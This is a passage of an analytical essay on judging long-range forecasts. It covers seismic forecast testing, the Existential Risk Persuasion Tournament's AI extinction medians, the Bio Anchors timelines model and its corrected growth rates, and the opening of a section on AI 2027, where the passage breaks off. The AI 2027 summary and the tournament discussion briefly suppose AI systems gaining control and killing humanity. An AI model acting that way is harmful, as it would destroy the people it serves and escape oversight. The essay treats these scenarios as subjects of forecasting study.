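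The method is still spreading. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) presents its design as preparation for a fully prospective experiment. One earthquake can set off a cascade of others, so the number in a given period is occasionally far above normal. The paper also warns that most evaluation methods do not explicitly model these extremes.

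Prospective tests are also slow when the relevant events are rare. Kagan and colleagues think a decisive test usually needs 15 to 20 events. California had 31 in five years because the test counted earthquakes down to magnitude 4.95. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above are about a hundred times rarer, so at the same rate, 15 of them would take well over two centuries. Seismologists can shorten the wait by pooling zones around the whole Pacific, as Nishenko did.

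## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: accuracy against simple baselines

Seismologists whose forecasts failed could wait for more earthquakes and count them, but forecasts of human extinction can't be tested that way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried an indirect test. It asked the same people for forecasts about the next few years and about the rest of the century, hoping that their accuracy on the short-term forecasts would help others judge the long-term ones.

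In 2025 the institute scored the first batch of short-range forecasts and found that individual participants had failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change. Under the first proposed ground for demotion, that is reason enough to stop basing decisions on their forecasts. But the questions were about things such as the price of hydrogen, and it is not obvious how skill at forecasting those relates to skill at forecasting extinction.

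### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, whose earlier successes were mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters.)

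The tournament had four stages, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main steps. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The merged teams discussed the questions again, and each member submitted a revised forecast. The organisers also offered prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better.

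The institute can reward accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer their predictions were to those answers.

### The long-run estimates

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. All the figures are medians. The totals in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from Hadshar.

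| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and four months of discussion barely changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where they would never face an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which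 time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

There are other reasons to be careful with these medians. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. Recruiting experts differently might have produced a different median. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so the numbers may partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is. The estimates may also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, which is plausible, but a much smaller effect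 could still be large.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, may be only weak evidence for the lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) put it at 0.24%. But superforecasters beat experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

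*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* nonetheless treats the tournament's estimates as the "gold standard" for the future risk of biological catastrophes, while warning that they may not be correct.

### What a century of survival would show

Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without AI having destroyed it. The superforecasters' median probability for that outcome was 99.62%, and the experts' was 97%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally credible would raise their credence in the superforecasters' estimate from 50% to 50.7%.

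Humanity would have to survive about 86 independent risks of this kind, each with the same pair of estimates, for survival to favour the lower estimate by 10 to 1. Survival to 2030 would be even weaker evidence. The median estimates for extinction from AI by then were 0.0001% and 0.02%, so survival would favour the lower one by only 1.0002 to 1. A catastrophe is likelier than extinction, so its absence is a little more informative, but a century without an AI catastrophe would still favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1.

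Extinction would favour the experts' forecasts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to compare them. Almost everything we can learn about these forecasters therefore has to come from other questions.

### Scores on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, and AI progress, including benchmarks. Some asked for a probability and others for a quantity such as a price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports accuracy on a common scale and gives the gaps between scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than about 84% of participants.

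Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

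The institute also scored two baselines, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", but they did not beat the trend extension.

The result for medians is the relevant one because the 3% and 0.38% that people quote for extinction from AI are also medians. It is more favorable to the forecasters than the result for individuals, but a median that is no more accurate than a trend line still meets the first ground for demotion.

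Medians help because errors in opposite directions cancel out. They cannot remove an error that most forecasters share, as happened on two subjects in the tournament.

### Misses on AI and on clean technology

Participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge across academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

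| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four outcomes favoured the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who predicted that correctly would be credited four times. At the other extreme, if the four outcomes are treated as a single piece of evidence, it favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The institute also selected these questions because the results were surprising. Across all 38 questions, the experts had no clear advantage.

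Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, 60 times the actual amount.

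Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have predicted AI progress well but overestimated progress in carbon capture. This is a reason not to conclude from the AI results alone that the experts understand the future better.

### Why the simple algorithms did well

The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Both kinds of question favor an algorithm that predicts no surprises.

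A crude rule can often outscore a perfectly calibrated forecaster on unlikely events. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. The forecaster assigns 5% to each, and the rule assigns 0%. There is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025. If exactly one happens, the forecaster wins narrowly, averaging 0.0925 against the rule's 0.1. Under the log score, the rule would receive an infinite penalty for that single event.

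With more questions, or more eventful ones, the calibrated forecaster would beat "no change". But there are only 38 questions, many of them about rare events, and they cover only a few years, so losing to "no change" is weak evidence that a forecaster lacks skill. Losing to trend extrapolation on a slow-moving quantity is stronger evidence, because the forecaster could have looked up the trend and used it.

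### Does this justify demoting the long-run estimates?

The first reason for demotion is that the extinction estimates have no track record of their own. People take them seriously because the forecasters have shown skill elsewhere. The short-range questions tested that skill in easy conditions, with plenty of data and only a few years to look ahead, and the forecasters' judgement did not improve on a trend line. It would be odd if it began to do so over 78 years, with no data on extinction. Karger and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for the stalemate, that people reason less carefully when they do not expect to be proved wrong. If so, their forecasts for 2100 should be worse than their forecasts for 2024.

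Defenders of the estimates can reply that the short-range questions test a different skill. This year's hydrogen price is the most useful information for forecasting next year's. Participants estimating the risk of extinction from AI argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means and incentive to kill everyone, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems. Those questions can't be settled by extrapolating a trend. Applied to extinction, the two winning algorithms both give a risk of about zero, because humanity still exists and its population is growing. Like any forecast that nothing will happen, these would outperform higher estimates until the catastrophe occurred.

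The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. We therefore cannot use short-run accuracy to decide which camp to believe. Nobody can measure long-run accuracy yet, so the result does not show whether short-run accuracy predicts it.

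Part of the reason is that the camps expected similar things in the short run. The institute found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least worried about AI, according to a passage of the full report quoted by a commenter on the announcement. If two groups expect much the same from the next few years, the outcomes will give little evidence about which group forecasts better. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good proxies for long-run outcomes would be "elusive".

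The defenders have the stronger argument about what the scores mean, but it does not justify basing decisions on the estimates. If short-range questions test a different skill, then the superforecasters' excellent record on them does not support their 0.38% estimate either. On either reading of the scores, there is no evidence that the people who produced the long-run medians are good at making such estimates.

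That justifies treating the medians as one input among several, but not archiving them. They draw on months of argument among people who far outperformed the public, and no simple algorithm gives a more credible figure. But because a second group of comparable accuracy estimates 3%, a funder should not set a budget by multiplying 0.38% by the value of the future.

Some decisions, such as where to spend the next dollar, would stay the same after the demotion because they depended little on which group's number was right. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked how to split $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

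### How far the AI misses carry over

The forecasting errors on AI benchmarks bear more directly on the extinction estimates than the overall scores do, because those estimates depend partly on the speed of AI progress. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check of how much, because it asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070.

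| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about arrival | 0.225% | 2% |
| If general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The first row differs from the earlier figures because only some participants answered the survey. If the superforecasters were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress and became certain that general AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise more than fourfold, to 1%. That is still half of the experts' estimate without that certainty. When both groups assume arrival by 2070, the ratio between their estimates falls only from about 9 to about 6. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous general AI would be, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that. The ratios are approximate because they come from the medians of 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts.

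A team could reasonably revise the superforecasters' estimate upwards because of the benchmark results, but those results don't show that the experts' 3% was right.

### Later forecasts about AI

Evidence since 2022 is mixed on whether forecasters who have seen AI move faster than expected correct for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

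| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
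| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch did not score the forecasts against baselines, but its figures can be used to compare them with a forecast of "no change". The median forecast was closer to the result on all five benchmarks and on revenue. This is true even if the "no change" forecast uses the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 model had reached by the time some people answered (24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified). "No change" was closer only on public opinion, which hardly moved. The contrast with the 2022 tournament supports the institute's explanation that "no change" did well there because so little changed.

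Trend extrapolation is a harder baseline to beat. Epoch thinks forecasters missed on Cybench partly because some ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how difficult the test seemed. Many respondents did extrapolate revenue, assuming it would double or triple each year, but they started from an outdated figure. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so a trend line would have missed too.

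Epoch also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. As in the tournament, people with quite different long-run views were about equally accurate in forecasting the next year.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, including three that earlier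 models had already solved between them. The forecast was still too low, but each additional problem solved raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

The panel's survey of April and May 2026 covered time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR, which measures these horizons, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. The forecasts can't be scored until the year ends, but they are likely to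 prove too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares panellists' answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 to a question about AI's impact by 2040. The top of the ten-point scale represents changes as great as the rise of humans. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. On that question, at least in this panel, this reverses the tournament's pattern of superforecasters being more cautious than experts.

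The risk estimates have not obviously followed. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts now see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% and 5%. Different people answered, so this does not show that experts have become less worried. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which the speed of AI accounted for only part of the disagreement about its danger.

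### Borrowed accuracy

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls them a promising supplement to human forecasts and notes that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Models can also answer more questions than people and update their answers every week. But accuracy on ordinary questions is the same kind of evidence that failed to settle anything in the tournament, so matching the superforecasters on ForecastBench makes a model's catastrophe forecasts no more credible than theirs.

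Forecasting skill may not carry over even to closely related questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI models on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The institute found this gap only by testing for it, and nobody can run the equivalent test on forecasts of extinction.

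A more promising approach is to choose short-range questions for what their answers would tell us about the long run. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Such a question is more useful than another benchmark score, provided both sides record in advance how much each answer should change their estimates.

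The tournament's next large batch of questions, including one on whether general AI exists, resolves in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030. If not, it will be hard to argue that the same skill extends to 2100.

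## Bio Anchors: a miss traced to one growth rate

The tournament's forecasters gave final probabilities, and an error in their median can't be traced to a particular assumption. Structural models are easier to inspect. The best-known structural model of when advanced AI will arrive is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released as a draft in 2020. Its median date was about 2050. Forecasts now mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and people who have revisited the model attribute the difference mainly to its estimate of how fast AI algorithms improve.

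If one wrong growth rate explains the miss, the model needs a new number and can keep its role. That diagnosis holds up fairly well for the measurable inputs. But the forecast date depends just as much on the estimate of how much computation advanced AI needs, which nobody has been able to check.

### How the model works

Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. She discussed this definition in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Training adjusts a neural network over a huge number of examples, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them.

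The first half of the model estimates how many operations a transformative system would need. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplies three quantities:

operations = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of activity at human speed. Cotra centred it on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. N is the number of episodes of that length it needs, which grows with the size of the network. The median requirement is about 10^31 operations if the horizon is seconds or minutes and about 10^38 if it is months or years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

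She therefore spread her bets over six hypotheses, the "anchors" of the title.

| Anchor | Guide to the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain performs while learning | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
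| Long-horizon network | Brain-scale network, feedback within months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

The evolution anchor is so large that, by Cotra's estimate, animal brains performed more computation in one second of evolutionary history than it took to train AlphaStar, a game-playing system that used about as much computation as GPT-3. She also gave training requirements below 10^23 operations a probability of about zero and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27, because some company would probably have built a transformative system already if 10^23 were enough.

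The second half of the model estimates how much computation people will be able to afford from three trends in spending on the largest training run, the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which improves when researchers get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective computation. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains how Cotra combined the two halves. For each year and each anchor, she calculated the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the amount needed, then averaged the chances using the weights above.

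Bio Anchors estimated a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Summaries differ on the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 2052, and Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives 2055.

### Two revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. Her main reason was that she no longer required a system that could do almost everything remote workers do. She now thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. A system that did this might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

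The new median is therefore partly a date for an easier event. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* also contains a small calculation that looks like evidence and isn't. Dividing the new odds for 2036 by the old ones, (0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85), gives about 3. Cotra took this to imply that her observations and further thinking since 2020 were three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036. But the ratio comes from her change of mind, so it cannot also support it. (Analysts of nuclear near misses face the same temptation.)

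In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He added feedback to the trends, which Cotra had drawn as simple lines. In his version, AI systems that can do some of the work attract investment and help with research, so hardware and algorithms improve faster. This brought the median date forward by about a decade, to 2043. Davidson's main question was how quickly AI would go from doing a little of the economy's work to doing all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that going from 20% of jobs to 100% would take about three years.

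### What the later data changed

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI later estimated that it grew 10.7 times a year. In the model, effective computation has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3's level. That takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, at a constant 3.6 times a year, and 12 / log₁₀(10.7), or about 12 years, at a constant 10.7. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from 2042 to 2032.

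The 3.6 is probably a slip, because the retrospective gives the same figure for the later growth of physical computation alone, and because it leads to 2042, eight years earlier than the median it is supposed to explain. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, puts the original growth rate at about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years and end in 2050, Cotra's median. The mistaken growth rate therefore added about 18 years to the forecast, not ten.

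Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody knows yet whether 2050 was wrong. People who call Bio Anchors a miss are comparing its date with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. The growth rates can already be checked, because Epoch estimated them from systems that companies have built. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will have been right by luck, since her model would have given a much earlier date with the right growth rates.

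### How much one input explains

Epoch estimates that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year, while Cotra and Davidson assumed 1.3. If total growth in the original model was 2.5 a year, physical computation must have grown by about 1.9, against a later estimate of 3.6, so the model's rates for both were too low. Astral Codex Ten considers the assumptions about spending and hardware prices close to the truth, and notes that the models ignored how training runs would get longer. But several small errors in the same direction multiply. The table repeats the simplified calculation with one correction at a time.

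| Correction | Growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Physical computation only | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 5.8 | 16 | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Algorithmic efficiency was the biggest single error, but not by much. Fixing either growth rate alone would have removed most of the gap.

The growth rates alone also do not explain the recalculated date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* ran Davidson's model with Epoch's growth figures and got late 2034, where the original run had given 2040. It also cut the estimate of the computation needed to automate the whole economy from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032, and both together gave late 2028. The reported date of "around 2030" is the average over several scenarios. The lower computation estimate is less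 well supported than the growth figures. It comes from a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the post acknowledges is hard to ground empirically.

Anyone can measure a growth rate separately, so a bad one is easy to find. Duhem's problem returns with the computation requirement, which no one can measure until someone builds the system. The requirement could affect the date as much as the growth rate does, because Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, or nearly 18 years at her original rate of growth.

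Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors hardly matter, because the high and low ones cancel out and leave an average near the most plausible one. It also considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out, since AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with Cotra's horizon, which is a property of training. A system trained on short steps may be able to chain them into long tasks, and Karnofsky gives the example of an essay written one sentence at a time. The short-horizon anchor implies a requirement of about 10^31 operations. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that leading systems in late 2024 had used about 10^27, even after counting algorithmic gains, so the anchor had not been tested.

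Cotra's requirement formula assumed that the training data a network needs grows with its size to the power 0.8. Researchers found in 2022 that data should grow in direct proportion to size. Taken alone, this correction implies more data for a very large network, and so a later date. An error like this can be offset by another in the opposite direction, so the final date can look plausible even when the formula contains both.

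It is still reasonable to claim that the structure survived. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from more computation, better algorithms have behaved roughly like a multiplier on it, and performance has kept improving as effective computation grew. Cotra assumed all of this when many people doubted it. This record supports using effective computation to measure progress, but not necessarily to predict when that progress will be enough.

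### Who named the weak input beforehand

In the original report, Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than the image study's because researchers had been working directly on those narrow benchmarks, and she expected progress towards a transformative system to be less direct. This was sensible, but it turned out to be the wrong way to adjust. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the available gains.

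The blogger Nostalgebraist also picked out this input, noting briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper and deserved little trust. His main argument, that the model merely restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, has held up poorly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, went further and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He had two more years of data than she did. A reader of Cotra's 2022 post had heard that efficiency was doubling every year, and asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years.

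These warnings deserve more credit than the recalculations, which were made after the outcome was known. Hobbhahn deserves the most because he predicted the direction of the error, whereas Nostalgebraist's warning would have fitted an error in either direction. Other early critics focused on different parts of the model. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that he mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach of blending rival anchors into one distribution. Nothing since 2020 has settled whether he was right.

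Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of distributions. This matters for sensitivity analysis, which varies each input over its plausible range to see how much the answer changes. Cotra did some of this informally by discussing which inputs mattered and letting readers change them.

A formal sensitivity analysis would have helped, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the simplified calculation, with physical growth left at 1.9, the range of halving times Cotra had, 13 to 36 months, gives dates from 2041 to 2051. That ten-year spread would have been a good reason to study the input more, since it was the one she had studied least. But the later estimate of 3 times a year means halving in under eight months, well outside that range, and sensitivity analysis can't supply values that nobody has considered.

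### Would another input have moved instead?

A commenter on the 2026 retrospective suggested, less charitably, in a thread on Astral Codex Ten that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have unintentionally adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that looking into the history had made him doubt this, because there was almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from, and even rounding in the other direction would have produced a date much too late.

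The commenter's answer was good, because Cotra's 2022 revision took a decade off the median through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The model therefore had other inputs that a reasonable person could change, which weakens the case for repairing it by replacing one number. If several sets of inputs can produce any date from 2030 to 2050, a popular date is not evidence that the inputs are right. This doesn't show that anyone chose inputs to suit a conclusion, and the commenter admitted that the suspicion is very hard to test. A team could protect itself by having different people set each input without seeing how it affects the date.

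### Why 2030 is not yet a success

The recalculated date agrees with what many people in the field now expect. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because those people have seen the same growth in computation and the same AI systems. Seismologists would call the recalculation a retrospective test.

The revision did produce new predictions, which by Lakatos's standard makes it better than an ad hoc repair. *Takeoff speeds update* predicted that leading AI companies' revenue would grow between three and ten times by the end of 2025. Epoch's figures show 4.8-fold growth, which counts slightly in the revision's favor, but the range was wide. The post's central scenario also has AI capable of automating about 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. These predictions would be much better tests if the post had specified how to measure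 them. The team behind a later model, AI 2027, has gone further and changed its equations as results came in.

The anchors also provide a way to test the model. If leading systems start from 10^27 effective operations in late 2024 and grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, they would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 around the end of 2028 and the long-horizon median of 10^38 around 2035. The second date is probably too early, because *Takeoff speeds update* doubts that companies can keep expanding physical computation at the present pace much beyond 2030. If effective computation passes these levels and nothing transformative happens, then either the estimated requirement or the assumption that computation is the bottleneck is wrong, and correcting the growth rates would not fix the model.

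### Pinpointing, bounding, or neither

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, rejected the method before any of these data came in. In Astral Codex Ten's 2022 paraphrase, he complains that people keep trying to predict when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains, and that this has never worked. He expects someone to publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world, showing that general AI is thirty years away. He thought new methods would make the calculation irrelevant, just as no gain in efficiency would have produced an aeroplane before people knew how to build one.

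If Yudkowsky is right, the model should be archived whatever growth rates it uses. Astral Codex Ten judges that no new paradigm of the kind he predicted had appeared by 2026. But he also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find faster ones first, so the date was too late either way. He seems to have been right about the direction of the error, for a reason that did not depend on any of the model's inputs. But his argument does not give a date, and someone deciding how urgently to fund safety research still has to assume one.

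Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism attacks assumptions about how AI will develop that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that the model leaves out factors that are bound to matter, and he thought it almost certain that nobody would build transformative AI in the way the model assumes. He valued the model for ruling out extreme views. His own probability of transformative AI by 2060 was 50%, and he had trouble understanding anyone below 25% or above 75%. For 2036, he could accept anything from 10% to 50%.

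Karnofsky wrote this in 2021, so he did not invent it to excuse the miss. But bounds can fail too. Anyone who now puts the median at 2030 must give more than 50% by 2036, which is outside Karnofsky's range. If current forecasts are right, his lower bound was useful against people who dismissed the whole idea, but his upper bound was too low. The outcome can't settle this, because a range of 10% to 50% is compatible with transformative AI either arriving by 2036 or not.

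The defence also limits how people may use the model. A bound can justify taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but not planning around 2050. This limit matters little for some decisions. Cotra wrote in 2022 that moving her median by ten years should in theory shift money towards AI risk. In practice it didn't, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could give away well.

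The measured growth rates can therefore remain one input among several, but the date is fit only for exploration until the requirement has passed a test. Open Philanthropy could have made the first part of that judgement early if, in 2020, Cotra had recorded a range for each growth rate and a rule to stop quoting the median if a later estimate fell outside it. With a range of 13 to 36 months for algorithmic progress, she would have had a warning by August 2022 from the reader's question about yearly doubling, and an estimate of under eight months would have triggered the rule.

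## The AI 2027 timelines model: revising the equations as results arrive

Bio Anchors had one major revision by its own author. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI, has revised its dates five times in nineteen months and explained the changes as it went, so its record is a good test of the third proposed ground for demotion, which concerns variables that a team adds after its forecasts miss.

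The group became known for *AI 2027*, a story it published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander as the writer. In the story, AI systems become superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for general AI to arrive, but their median dates were later. They also never expected the details to come true. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any specific claim about what goals an AI will have will be improbable. The forecasts are in the appendices, and the most disputed one estimates when AI will take over the programming in AI research.

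### The model of April 2025

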